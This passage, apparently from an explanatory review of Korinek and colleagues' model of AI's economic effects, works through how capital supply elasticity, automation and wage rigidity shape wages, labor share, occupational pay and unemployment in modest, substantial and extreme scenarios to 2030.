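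The effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit to workers. Moll and colleagues simulated an automation shock sized to match the rise in the US capital share between 1980 and 2014. Productivity rose 2.5 percent and the return on wealth rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. In the long run, the average wage fell by 1 percent, whereas it would have risen if the return had stayed constant.

Anthropic added this channel to its scenarios after outside economists who read a draft, including Moll and Restrepo, pointed out that AI could raise the returns to capital.

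### How readily capital grows

The capital supply elasticity, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price rises 1 percent. At ε = 0, AI brings in no new capital. At ε = ∞, investors supply any amount at the existing return, the case Caselli and Manning analyzed.

To find the rental price, the model sets this supply equal to demand. To a first approximation,

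rental price change ≈ [ m·d·a + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ)·a) × ψ·m·d / 0.4 ] / (ε + σ/0.6)

The numerator is the extra capital firms would want if the rental price did not change. In the substantial scenario it is 0.054 + 0.118 = 0.172, or about 17 log points. The 0.054 is the extra capital needed to match higher output, and the 0.118 comes from automation, which gives capital work that people used to do. The denominator is 3 + 0.83, because each 1 percent increase in the price raises the supply of capital by 3 percent and reduces demand for it by 0.83 percent. Dividing 0.172 by 3.83 gives 0.045, which converts from logs to a 4.6 percent rise in the rental price.

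Nobody has measured ε for an AI investment boom. Korinek and colleagues started from Moll and colleagues, who assumed that, over decades, capital grows by about 50 percent for each percentage point added to the net return. With a rental price of 11.5 percent, this implies an ε of about 6. Moll and colleagues consider their figure conservative because much of the evidence points to a less responsive supply. Korinek and colleagues halved ε to 3 because capital has only a few years to adjust before 2030.

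They acknowledge that 3 is still more than the economy could finance from five years of saving at historical rates, but defend it by arguing that automated cognitive work mostly needs computing capacity, which companies can build in a year or two with money from investors around the world.

The authors reran two scenarios with other values of ε and left everything else unchanged:

| Start of 2030 | Capital stock, % above no-AI path | GDP, % above no-AI path | Average wage, % above no-AI path | Net return to capital, % a year |
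|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, ε = 1 | 9.3 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 7.6 |
| Substantial, ε = 3 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Substantial, ε = 6 | 15.7 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Substantial, ε = ∞ | 18.2 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Extreme, ε = 1 | 33.5 | 21.3 | −9.2 | 10.3 |
| Extreme, ε = 3 | 56.3 | 32.4 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Extreme, ε = 6 | 67.1 | 37.2 | 18.3 | 7.5 |
| Extreme, ε = ∞ | 82.2 | 43.3 | 30.1 | 6.5 |

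GDP rises a good deal in every row, but the effect on the average wage is positive in some rows and negative in others. At ε = 1 in the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.2 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Without AI it would have grown only about 6 percent from mid-2026, so it ends below its starting level.

This is consistent with earlier theory. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) showed that when the amount of capital is fixed, automation lowers the labor share and can lower wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek's earlier paper with Suh, the effect of automation on output also depends on the amount of capital. Automating everything only doubles output when there are equal amounts of capital and labor, but raises it elevenfold when there is ten times as much capital as labor.

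### Could the economy build that much?

The model's capital stock is about three and a half times GDP, or roughly $110 trillion in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario with ε = 3, the growth shown in the capital column brings it to about $180 trillion by the start of 2030. The economy would have to add around $20 trillion of capital a year, after replacing whatever wears out. GDP rises from $32 trillion to $44 trillion over the same period, so more than half of the country's output would have to go into new capital. On the no-AI path, the capital stock grows by a little over $2 trillion a year.

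The substantial scenario needs less, about $6 trillion a year, but that is still nearly three times the no-AI amount. The extreme scenario needs about $13 trillion a year even with ε = 1.

Other countries could finance and build part of this. Computing equipment also tends to get cheaper, so each dollar would buy more. The model can't represent that directly because its single kind of capital covers both office buildings and AI chips. Still, the extreme scenario seems unlikely to come with as much capital as ε = 3 implies. If investment fell short, the scenario's 9.7 percent wage gain would shrink and could become a loss.

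A second omission, the link between growth and the return to capital, makes the wage results look optimistic. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save today, so they require a higher return. In the textbook formula, with the preferences that Moll and colleagues assumed, each extra percentage point of lasting growth adds two points to the return. The extreme scenario reaches growth of over 15 percent a year with a net return of just 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues recognize that including the link could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it in a later version of the model.

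### When AI lowers the average wage

Wages fall below the no-AI path when the higher rental price takes more than the whole productivity gain. By combining the equations for wages and the rental price, Korinek and colleagues find the lowest ε at which AI still raises the average wage:

ε* ≈ (1/0.6) × [ 0.4 − σ + ψ × ( (1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ) ) ]

For the substantial scenario this is

(1/0.6) × [ −0.1 + 0.75 × (0.75/0.45 − 0.5) ] = 1.3

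and for the extreme scenario

(1/0.6) × [ −0.1 + 0.90 × (1/0.80 − 0.5) ] = 1.0

The threshold does not depend on the affected share or diffusion. Using AI on twice as many tasks doubles both the productivity gain and the pressure on the rental price, so wages change more but in the same direction. The direction depends on how much work AI takes from people, net of new tasks, compared with how much it saves on each task. The extreme scenario automates more, but it has the lower threshold because each use of AI saves much more.

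Automation that saves little money, which Acemoglu and Restrepo have called "so-so" technology, is the worst case for workers. If an AI system costs 5 percent less than the bookkeeper it replaces, the entire wage goes to the owners of capital and the economy gains almost nothing.

The size of the gain is also one of the least certain inputs. If the typical gain in 2030 were only 0.15, as in some of the controlled trials, and the substantial scenario were otherwise unchanged, ε* would be 5.5, well above the paper's value of 3, and the average wage would end between 1 and 2 percent below its no-AI path. Weaker AI would therefore be worse for the average worker in this model if firms automated just as many tasks with it, which they would, since even a small saving makes them switch.

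Changing the other inputs has a similar effect. Combining the substantial scenario's gain of 0.45 with the extreme scenario's heavy automation and lack of new tasks gives a threshold of 2.4, only 0.6 below 3.

### Where the approximation fails

According to the formula, wages in the extreme scenario should be roughly unchanged at ε = 1. The rerun shows them down 9.2 percent. The formula comes from the first-order version of the model, which is reliable only for small changes, and the extreme scenario is far from small. There are three ways to estimate the threshold:

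| Lowest ε at which AI raises the average wage | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Exact equations without labor market frictions | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Smooth curve through the paper's reruns | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The thresholds are higher under the exact equations, and the order of the two scenarios is reversed. One reason is that the TFP gain is smaller than Hulten's theorem implies, which leaves less to share. The other is that capital's share of income rises as AI automates tasks, while the first-order formula holds it fixed. At the start, capital earns 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, so a 1 percent increase in the rental price of capital lowers wages by two thirds of a percent. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, capital earns 55 percent and labor 45 percent, and the same increase lowers wages by 1.2 percent.

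The reruns give lower thresholds than the exact equations because they include labor market frictions, which raise the reported average wage. That average covers only people who have jobs. When cognitive workers lose their jobs and can't quickly find others, the remaining workers are scarcer and earn more. Cognitive pay also takes time to fall. At ε = 3 in the extreme scenario, the average wage would be about 7 percent above the no-AI path if everyone who lost a job found a new one immediately. The reported figure is higher, at 9.7 percent, because 11.9 percent of the labor force is unemployed and earning no wage.

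## How income shifts from workers to owners of capital

When AI automates a task in the model, the entire wage for that task becomes income for the owners of capital, however little money the switch saves. This is the main reason the labor share falls in all three scenarios. Two weaker forces also affect the labor share. Cheaper automated work raises it by leaving buyers with more to spend on the work people still do, and a higher rental price lowers it.

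### Three forces on the labor share

Suppose a client pays $100 for a set of accounts, and all of it goes to a bookkeeper. When AI takes over the bookkeeping in the substantial scenario, spending on accounts falls to about $80, which goes to the owners of capital. The other $20 is spent on work that people still do, which raises wages there. One new human task also appears for every four that AI takes over, which returns another $25 to workers. Workers therefore lose $55 of the original $100.

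The $25 comes out of capital's share because the model keeps the total range of tasks fixed, so each new human task replaces an old task that machines performed.

Korinek and colleagues write the three forces as a sum of log changes:

labor share change ≈ −(1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d + (1 − σ)·ψ·m·d·a − (1 − σ) × (0.4/0.6) × rental price change

The first term is the work that AI automates, minus the new human tasks. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent of labor's task instances (0.75 × 0.12), so this term is −0.75 × 0.09 = −0.068.

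The second term is the extra spending on human work, which arises because tasks are complements. It adds 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.45 = 0.020.

In the third term, complementarity reduces workers' share of income. When capital becomes more expensive to rent, buyers cut back on the tasks it performs by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so they spend more on them. With a rental price increase of 0.045, this term is −0.015.

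The three terms add up to −0.062 before rounding, which would put the labor share at 56.4 percent, compared with the exact figure of 56.1 percent. In the extreme scenario, the terms are −0.270, +0.108 and −0.056, and the approximation gives 48.2 percent, compared with the exact figure of 45.2 percent. The approximation overstates how much spending returns to human work when the savings are large, and it holds capital's share of income at 40 percent.

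The exact formula is

labor share = 1 − [0.4 + 0.6·ψ·m·d × (e^(−(1−σ)·a) − ρ)] × e^((1−σ) × rental price change)

It can be split into steps that show what happens to workers' $60 out of every $100 of national income:

| Workers' part of each $100 of income | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60.00 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| Wages for tasks that AI automates | −1.20 | −5.40 | −16.20 |
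| Wages for new tasks | +0.60 | +1.35 | 0 |
| Extra spending on work people still do | +0.17 | +1.09 | +5.34 |
| Higher rental price of capital | −0.15 | −0.94 | −3.93 |
| Start of 2030 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The last two adjustments nearly cancel in the first two scenarios, so the labor share mostly depends on how much work AI automates, net of new tasks. For the same reason, uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution (σ) matters less than it might seem. At σ = 1, both adjustments disappear, and the labor share would be about 56 percent in the substantial scenario and 43.8 percent in the extreme one.

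The automation share matters much more. If AI in the substantial scenario assisted workers but never replaced them, the exact equations, without labor market frictions, would put the labor share at 59.7 percent. GDP would rise by less, nearly 5 percent, because the economy would add less capital, but the average wage would end a little over 4 percent above its no-AI path instead of 1.9 percent.

### Where the extra income goes

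The next table shows who receives the income in 2030, for every $100 of GDP on the no-AI path:

| Dollars, start of 2030 | No AI | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages in cognitive occupations | 37.4 | 35.7 | 25.8 |
| Wages in all other occupations | 22.6 | 25.1 | 34.5 |
| Income of capital owners | 40.0 | 47.6 | 72.6 |
| GDP | 100.0 | 108.3 | 132.4 |

In the extreme scenario the labor share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, and the two changes cancel: 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60. Workers as a group receive about $60 with or without AI, and practically the whole increase in GDP goes to capital. (The incomes in the last column add up to slightly more than GDP, probably because firms briefly keep some cognitive workers whose pay exceeds what they produce.)

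Whether total labor income rises, falls or stays the same depends on the model's parameters, especially how easily the economy adds capital. In the paper's reruns of the extreme scenario, labor income ends 17 percent below its no-AI path when the capital supply elasticity is 1, and 17 percent above it when investors supply any amount of capital at the existing return.

Capital income rises 81 percent because there is 56 percent more capital and each unit of it rents for 16 percent more. Only about $6 of the additional $33 is a windfall for people who already own capital, in the form of a higher return on capital that would have existed anyway. The other $26 or so is income from additional machines, buildings and computers, and nearly $10 of that covers their wear and tear. If foreign investors finance the additional capital, their part of the income leaves the country, although it still counts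 toward US GDP.

### Compensating cognitive workers

Korinek and colleagues ask whether the people who gain in the extreme scenario could compensate those who lose. Without AI, cognitive workers would earn 62.4 percent of the $60 that goes to labor, or $37.40. In the extreme scenario their total wages are 31 percent lower, a loss of $11.60. A transfer of that amount would be about 9 percent of that scenario's larger GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

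According to the paper, this transfer would leave the rest of the economy "more than 20 percent ahead". The paper's figures imply a gain of about 52 percent. Without AI, everyone other than cognitive workers would receive $62.60. After the transfer restores cognitive workers' income to $37.40, $95 of the $132.40 remains for everyone else.

The lower figure, $20.80, probably comes from subtracting the $11.60 loss from the $32.40 gain in GDP, but that gain is already net of the loss. Everyone else gains $44 before the transfer and $32.40 after it.

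The 31 percent figure is also for occupations, and some of the people who used to work in them have moved to others. The paper's employment and unemployment figures imply that a net of nearly 5 percent of the labor force has moved from cognitive to other occupations by 2030. These people earn about $4 of the $34.50 in the second row of the table. If the aim is to compensate people who started out in cognitive jobs, the loss is closer to $8, or 6 percent of GDP, counting their new pay.

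The transfer would be hard to pay for with a tax on capital income alone. The $11.60 is 16 percent of all capital income, and a flat tax at that rate would lower the rental price that investors keep from 13.3 percent to about 11.2 percent, less than the 11.5 percent they would receive without AI. Under the model's rule for the supply of capital, investors would then not provide the extra capital that most of the GDP gain depends on. A government could raise part of the money by taxing the higher wages outside cognitive work, or accept a smaller GDP gain.

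Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers of this size in response to new technology. They point to the US regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, where compensation mostly did not happen on its own.

The problem is much smaller in the substantial scenario. The cognitive wage bill falls 4.6 percent, so the loss is $1.70, and compensating for it would cost about 1.6 percent of GDP. Everyone else would still be 13 percent better off.

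### When automation saves little

The more automation saves, the more spending returns to human work. For every $100 in wages for work that AI automates, about $33 returns to workers in the extreme scenario, where the gain is 0.80, and $20 in the substantial scenario, where it is 0.45. With a gain of 0.05, which Acemoglu and Restrepo would call "so-so" automation, only $2.50 would return.

Korinek and colleagues illustrate the danger that AI raises GDP while lowering labor income by combining inputs from two scenarios. They take AI's reach, its use and the gain per instance from the substantial scenario, and the automation share, the lack of new tasks and the difficulty of changing occupation from the extreme one. They set the capital supply elasticity to 1. GDP ends 7.2 percent above its no-AI path, but total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income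 would take a transfer equal to 84 percent of the GDP gain.

The paper concludes that compensation would use up most of the gains in a case like this, which repeats the earlier mistake. The transfer is about $6 for every $100 of no-AI GDP. Once cognitive workers have their old income back, everyone else still shares the full $7.20 increase and ends up 11.5 percent ahead. A more useful comparison is between the transfer and what the winners gain before they pay it. In this case they would have to give up 46 percent of their gains, which is a heavy burden but leaves them more than half. The share is 26 percent in the extreme scenario and 17 percent in the substantial one.

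AI still cuts the cost of each instance by 36 percent in this example, so it isn't really so-so automation either. Workers do badly because AI automates a lot and creates no new tasks, and because the supply of capital is limited. If the gain were 0.15 and the other inputs stayed the same, GDP would be about 6.5 percent above its no-AI path and total labor income about 10 percent below it, according to the exact equations without labor market frictions. TFP would be only about 1 percent higher. Most of the extra GDP would be income from additional capital.

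### Compared with the decline since 1980

In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls 3.9 points by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this only slightly less than the US decline over the four decades after 1980, citing a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that is too early to cover the whole period. Karabarbounis found in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2023) that by 2022 the US labor share was at its lowest since the Great Depression.

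The official Bureau of Labor Statistics series shows a much larger fall, from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). This drop of almost 11 percentage points is nearly three times as large as the one in the substantial scenario.

Part of the official decline may come from the way the bureau estimates the earnings of the self-employed. Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin attributed a third of the decline to this method, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*. After correcting for it, they found a fall of a little over 4 points between the 1948–87 and 2010–12 averages. Giandrea and Sprague presented evidence against their conclusion in the bureau's journal.

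The paper's comparison therefore holds for a corrected measure that ended more than a decade ago, but it understates the fall in the official series up to 2026. The labor share would still fall unusually fast in the substantial scenario, by about 1.1 points a year, compared with 0.4 points a year in the official series since 2000.

In the modest scenario, AI lowers the labor share by 0.6 points by 2030, a change that would be hard to see in the official data. In the figures that Popular Information reported, the official share fell 0.9 points, from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 percent in the second. The government then revised the underlying data in September. The bureau now describes the third quarter's 53.0 percent as the lowest on record, so it must have raised its second-quarter figure by at least 0.2 points, a third of the modest scenario's fall.

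### Why the model starts at 60 percent

The model's conventional 60 percent is closer to the official figures of two decades ago than to those of 2026. The measures also differ in what they count.

The official labor share series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. It leaves out government and nonprofit institutions, where most of the measured output is pay, and owner-occupied housing, which generates income but employs almost nobody. The model's labor share is meant to cover the whole economy.

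Broader coverage alone doesn't explain the gap. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of all US income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That measure doesn't count any self-employment earnings as labor income.

A plumber who owns a business earns money both from her own work and from her van, tools and customer list. The government knows only the total, as *Estimating the US labor share* explains, so economists have to assume how much comes from each. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that business owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector and counts the rest as capital income. A different assumption would change the measured labor share even if nobody's income changed.

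The labor and capital shares also depend on what counts as total income. GDP includes sales and property taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners of capital, and the model has no such taxes. Removing them from total income raises the labor share. GDP also includes the income that replaces worn-out capital. Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* excludes this depreciation and finds that capital receives at most 31.7 percent of net income, even if all business owners' income counts as capital income. Without depreciation, the model's initial capital share falls from 40 percent to 27 percent, which is within that limit. This net share rises to 43 percent in the extreme scenario.

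If the model started with a labor share of 53 percent, the exact equations without labor market frictions would give a share of 49.4 percent in 2030 in the substantial scenario, a fall of 3.6 points instead of 3.9. The average wage would end about 1.4 percent above its no-AI path instead of 1.9 percent, because a higher rental price of capital lowers wages more when capital's share is larger.

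## Why pay falls behind in cognitive jobs and rises elsewhere

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much in 2030 as they would without AI, but pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower and pay in all other occupations is 33.6 percent higher. AI reduces demand for workers in cognitive occupations, and people are slow to move to jobs where more workers are needed.

### How many workers each group needs

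Korinek and colleagues start with a simpler economy in which people can change occupation instantly and everyone earns the same wage. Each group's target is the number of workers it would have in that economy.

To find the targets in the substantial scenario, imagine 100 units of work before AI, with 62.4 in cognitive occupations and 37.6 in all others. By 2030, AI plays a part in 12 of the cognitive units. It does 9 of them alone and helps workers with the other 3. Those 3 units take 36 percent less labor each, and customers want 25 percent more of them, so they end up needing as much labor as 2.4 units used to. New tasks add another 2.25 units:

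100 − 12 + 2.4 + 2.25 = 92.65

The labor force is the same size but now shares 92.65 units of work. The other occupations still have 37.6 units, which are now 40.6 percent of the total, so they need 7.9 percent more workers. Cognitive occupations need 4.8 percent fewer. The percentages differ because the cognitive group is larger.

The paper's formula does the same calculation in logs:

growth in the other occupations' target = −ln(1 − m·d × [1 − ρ·ψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−(1−σ)·a)])

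= −ln(1 − 0.12 × [1 − 0.19 − 0.20]) = 0.076

About nine tenths of this shift comes from automation, after subtracting the effect of new tasks. The rest comes from AI that assists workers, because extra demand makes up for only about half of the labor this assistance saves.

Calculating demand for workers in the other occupations gives the same number. AI doesn't change how they work, so at a given wage, the number of people employers need rises in proportion to output. Each 1 percent increase in the wage reduces that number by half a percent. Leaving aside the small effect of faster research, full employment would put output 8.5 log points above the no-AI path and the common wage 1.7 above it. Demand for these workers would then be 8.5 − 0.5 × 1.7, or about 7.6, log points above that path.

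The targets don't depend on how easily the economy can add capital. Scarce capital lowers output, which reduces demand for workers in the other occupations, but it also lowers the wage, which raises demand for them by the same amount.

In the modest scenario, the formula gives the other occupations 1.3 percent more workers and the cognitive group 0.8 percent fewer. In the extreme scenario, it gives the other occupations 39 percent more and the cognitive group 23 percent fewer.

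### Why an electrician's pay rises

Anthropic uses construction as an example. If AI speeds up design and permitting, developers can start more projects. They then need more electricians, because AI doesn't wire the buildings.

If enough people could become electricians right away, electricians' pay would rise 1.9 percent in the substantial scenario, the same as everyone else's. But by 2030 noncognitive occupations have only about 5 percent more workers, rather than the 7.9 percent they would have if people could switch right away. Employers compete for these workers, and pay rises until demand matches supply.

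Pay in the other occupations has to rise a lot, because construction firms can't easily replace wiring with cheaper blueprints. A 2 percent increase in pay reduces the number of workers they want by only 1 percent, so each 1 percent shortage of workers raises pay by about 2 percent. In the extreme scenario, the other occupations have roughly 14 percent more workers but need 39 percent more.

By the same arithmetic, if there are 1 percent too many cognitive workers, their pay has to fall by about 2 percent before employers will hire them all.

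### Slow pay cuts and layoffs

In the model, cognitive pay moves gradually toward each month's market-clearing wage, at which employers would hire everyone in the cognitive workforce, including those who have lost their jobs, apart from the usual few between jobs. The wage rigidity ξ (xi) is the fraction of the gap between the two wages that would remain after a year, and the paper sets it at 0.5.

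If the market-clearing wage for cognitive work dropped 10 percent below the common wage and stayed there, cognitive pay would be about 5 percent below the common wage after one year and 7.5 percent after two. In the scenarios, the market-clearing wage keeps falling as AI spreads, so actual pay stays above it.

While pay is too high to clear the market, firms want fewer cognitive workers than they have. They first replace fewer of the people who leave, and lay workers off only if that isn't enough. In normal times, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave each month, so a firm with 1,000 of them loses about 6. If the firm wants 4 fewer, it hires 2 replacements, and if it wants 15 fewer, it hires nobody and lays off 9.

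In the substantial scenario, firms' target for cognitive employment falls by about 2 percent in the final year, or less than 0.2 percent a month. Firms can make the whole reduction through normal departures, without layoffs. Unemployment still rises because people who leave their jobs find fewer openings. In the extreme scenario, the target falls by about 14 percent in the final year, which is more than normal departures can cover, so firms lay people off.

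### Pay in 2030

The table compares pay after inflation with the no-AI path and, approximately, with its level in mid-2026:

| Pay at the start of 2030, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, compared with no-AI path | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| All other, compared with no-AI path | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Cognitive, compared with mid-2026 | +6 | +6 | −6 |
| All other, compared with mid-2026 | +7 | +12 | +40 |

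Cognitive workers earn less than they did in 2026 only in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues describe their pay in that scenario as "slightly lower" than in mid-2026, but the cut is around 6 percent. Without AI, pay would have grown by about 6 percent over the period, and in this scenario it ends 11.5 percent below that level.

By 2030 in that scenario, the other occupations pay about 50 percent more than cognitive ones. A laid-off analyst who becomes an electrician earns the full electrician's wage from the first day, because the model has no beginners' pay. But studies the paper cites find that displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less, and that people who change occupation lose the most.

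### What happens if pay adjusts faster or slower

Anthropic reran the scenarios with other values of ξ. When ξ is 0, pay clears the market every month. At 0.75, half of the gap closes in about two and a half years, and at 0.9 that takes almost seven.

| Start of 2030 | Cognitive pay, % from no-AI path | Other pay, % from no-AI path | Cognitive jobs, % change since mid-2026 | Cognitive unemployment, % | GDP, % above no-AI path |
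|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, ξ = 0.5 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.9 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Substantial, ξ = 0.75 | +0.7 | +4.5 | −4.6 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Substantial, ξ = 0.9 | +1.4 | +3.7 | −5.0 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Extreme, ξ = 0 | −42.2 | +70.1 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 36.6 |
| Extreme, ξ = 0.5 | −11.5 | +33.6 | −21.5 | 17.9 | 32.4 |
| Extreme, ξ = 0.75 | −2.9 | +25.8 | −25.9 | 21.7 | 30.5 |
| Extreme, ξ = 0.9 | +2.8 | +21.1 | −28.5 | 24.0 | 29.2 |

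The choice of ξ makes little difference in the substantial scenario, but in the extreme scenario it determines whether cognitive workers mainly suffer low pay or unemployment.

Both ends of the extreme range are hard to believe. With fully flexible pay, the other occupations pay almost three times as much as cognitive ones, yet cognitive employment barely falls. In the model, people change groups only after a spell of unemployment, and a pay gap doesn't make anyone more likely to quit, so hardly anyone moves if nobody loses a job. Real accountants would start leaving long before electricians earned three times their salary, which would limit the fall in pay.

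The problem at ξ = 0.9 is that the model makes cognitive pay slow to fall relative to the common wage, which AI raises. Pay for cognitive workers therefore ends up about 9 percent higher than in 2026, after inflation, while 24 percent of the cognitive workforce is unemployed. Employers may be reluctant to cut pay, but they would be unlikely to give raises that large with so many applicants available.

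Rigid pay leaves cognitive workers with more income as a group. At ξ = 0.9, their total wages end about 27 percent below the no-AI path, rather than about 43 percent below it with flexible pay, because firms cut jobs by a smaller percentage than pay would otherwise fall. But the loss falls more heavily on those without work, and GDP is lower.

### The evidence on wage rigidity

Economists have no agreed value for ξ. Studies of people who stay in their jobs suggest that it is high. Employers usually change base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, so inflation alone could take a decade to close a large gap. Based on this evidence, Korinek and colleagues think ξ could be near 0.9. Studies of people who change jobs suggest that pay is much more flexible, since the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity.

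The authors set ξ, which describes how quickly one group's pay falls behind everyone else's, at 0.5 because they expect employers to adjust faster to a shock that is large, visible and permanent. They point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that pay fell several percent behind prices in the inflation of 2021–23. The inflation example is weak support because inflation reduced real pay across the economy, rather than one group's pay relative to everyone else's.

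Even without pay cuts, a freeze could push cognitive pay well below the no-AI path. On that path, pay grows about 3.7 percent a year in dollars if inflation is 2 percent. Freezing cognitive salaries from mid-2026 to 2030 would leave them about 12 percent below it, close to the extreme scenario's result. But most of the pressure on pay in this scenario comes after 2027, and a two-year freeze would leave salaries only 7 percent below the path. Employers would have to make up the difference with pay cuts or lower-paid new hires. A value of 0.5 therefore seems reasonable, but it may be somewhat low if employers wait until the pressure is obvious.

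### Will exposed occupations shrink?

Some of the economists who reviewed Anthropic's draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. They might grow instead.

In the model, the cognitive group's share of employment can't grow if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, because customers buy more cognitive work when it gets cheaper, but not enough to keep everyone busy. If AI only assisted people, the group's share would grow with any σ above 1. With automation as well, σ would have to be above about 2.4 in the modest scenario and 3.6 in the substantial one. These values are high for cognitive work as a whole. A single occupation could grow much more easily if AI mostly assists its workers and its customers are sensitive to price.

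The model also treats all cognitive workers as interchangeable. Other economists have dropped this assumption, and in their models the effect on an occupation depends on which of its tasks are automated. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerks after computers automated their routine work. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes more training. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled work, such as checking prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

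Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Over the same years, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson argue that the remaining accounting work was harder, so fewer people were qualified to do it, while the remaining inventory work was easier, so more people were.

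They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, using job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. Pay rose and employment fell, relative to other occupations, where automation removed the less expert tasks. The opposite happened where it removed the more expert ones.

This only partly supports the reviewers' objection. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to lose workers, as in Anthropic's model, although pay in those occupations did not fall. They measured each occupation against the average, so their results are consistent with some cognitive occupations growing while the group as a whole shrinks. They also acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks: each clerk became more productive and customers didn't want that much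 more accounting. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand is sensitive to price, while Anthropic's assumes the opposite.

Workers in the same occupation can also fare very differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) estimates people's skills at different tasks from their job choices and wages, then simulates language models automating part of each task, according to the Eloundou ratings. In the simulation, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average because they can spend more time on what they do best. The average worker in a highly exposed occupation loses because machines take over the work that people chose the job for.

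People who stayed in highly exposed occupations had both the largest gains and the largest losses. A financial analyst who is better with clients than with spreadsheets may earn more once AI handles the spreadsheets. An analyst whose main strength is spreadsheets may earn less and have no better job to move to, since the other jobs that use that skill have also lost value. Other workers move into the exposed occupations. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which AI fully automated the processing and analysis of records. Average pay rose in the occupations that did a lot of this work, and the people who gained most were newcomers with good people skills whose weakness at records had kept them out.

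As in Anthropic's model, the value of skilled manual work, such as an electrician's, rises in Freund and Mann's simulation, and the value of analytical skill falls. But they assume an unlimited supply of capital at a constant price and no unemployment, which makes their model more favorable to workers.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) adds the possibility that AI makes tasks easier, so that less skilled people can do them. In its simulations, administrative occupations such as financial clerks shrink sharply, while construction and manufacturing become more important. These job shifts resemble those in Anthropic's model, but the pay results differ. In the paper, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most, because easier work attracts more competition. In Anthropic's model, growing occupations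 always gain in relative pay because they are short of workers.

Other research also supports the direction of the Anthropic result. Liu and colleagues (2025) expect AI to shift demand toward occupations with lower pay and less education, which would reverse the pattern of the past two centuries. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues linked patents to US earnings records and found that labor-saving technology lowers the earnings of workers exposed to it.

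In response to this objection, Korinek and colleagues cite the research on expertise and task bundles, acknowledge that there can be gains as well as losses within an exposed occupation, and say that their model does not yet include these effects. McCrory, one of the authors, has also said that AI, as used so far, looks more like a technology that makes skilled people more productive than one that replaces jobs on a large scale, according to Zhao Ying's (2026) report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn on a talk at Harvard.

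If the critics are right about even some cognitive occupations, the model probably overstates unemployment. A displaced bookkeeper could then look for work in a growing office occupation, which is a much smaller change than becoming an electrician. Pay outside cognitive work would also rise less, because fewer people would need to move there.

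## How displaced workers look for new jobs and why unemployment rises

In the extreme scenario, 11.9 percent of the labor force is unemployed at the start of 2030, while employers outside cognitive work advertise far more jobs than they can fill. Korinek and colleagues assume that changing occupation is very hard, so few cognitive workers in the scenario get those jobs.

### One month in the model

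Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job in March and starts looking for work in April. Her chances of finding it depend on how many jobs employers advertise that month and how many other people want them.

Cognitive employers advertise only for the replacements they still need, so in months with layoffs they advertise nothing. Other employers replace everyone who leaves and also try to fill part of their shortfall, the gap between the workers they have and their target. The posting speed θ (theta) is the fraction of the shortfall they try to fill each month. If they are short of 1,000 workers and θ is 0.25, they try to hire 250 that month. Employers normally fill about 65 percent of their openings within a month, so they advertise roughly three jobs for every two people they want.

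The bookkeeper looks for work in both groups, but the search discount μ (mu) makes her search less effective outside cognitive occupations. When μ is 0.17, six unemployed cognitive workers have about the same effect on the market for other jobs as one person who used to work there:

searchers for cognitive jobs = cognitive unemployed + μ × other unemployed

searchers for other jobs = μ × cognitive unemployed + other unemployed

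If she finds nothing in April, she tries again in May, with the same chances as someone who has just lost a job. If an electrical contractor hires her, she immediately joins the other group, and the discount then applies to any return to bookkeeping.

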